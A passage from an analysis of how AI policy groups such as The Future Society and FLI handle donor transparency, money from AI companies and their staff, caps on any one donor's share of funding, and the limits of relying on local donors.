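Friends of Europe promises to name the "ultimate funder". A group whose donors are already public can easily make the same promise, but The Future Society could lose 38 percent of its budget by making it, if a donor who insisted on anonymity took the money elsewhere.

FLI takes no money from AI companies, including Elon Musk's. The policy protects it from the charge that it works for the firms it criticises, but doesn't settle whether to accept money from their owners and staff. A group that refused money from Anthropic but accepted it from the company's co-founders would gain little independence.

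A group that also refused donations from Anthropic's staff would give up a lot of money. At the June valuation, one ten-thousandth of Anthropic is worth about $96 million, nearly three times everything Tallinn's fund recommended in its 2025 round. Many employees plan to give, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. The group could end up much poorer than less strict rivals, which would then do most of the advocacy in Brussels.

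The Future Society's 2023 figures illustrate how much a limit on any one donor's share could reduce a group's budget. If it had let no donor supply more than 25 percent of its budget, and had found no new money, only DALHAP would have had to give less, and the budget would have fallen by 17 percent, to about €1.65 million. With a 20 percent limit, four donors would have had to give less. Because each cut shrinks the total and so lowers the limit for the other donors, the budget would have fallen by 44 percent, to about €1.12 million.

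A limit on each donor's share of funding is also less effective than it seems if the donors have similar interests. Five investors in Anthropic who each gave 20 percent of a group's funding would satisfy the rule.

Finding local donors answers only the objection about outsiders. Tallinn is a local donor for a European group, but he is also the donor with the Anthropic investment. In India, local money frees a group from the FCRA, but Indian donors got nervous about the Centre for Policy Research once the government had turned against it. A local billionaire also has more to lose from a quarrel with the local government than an American does, and may be quicker to ask a think tank to tone down a report.
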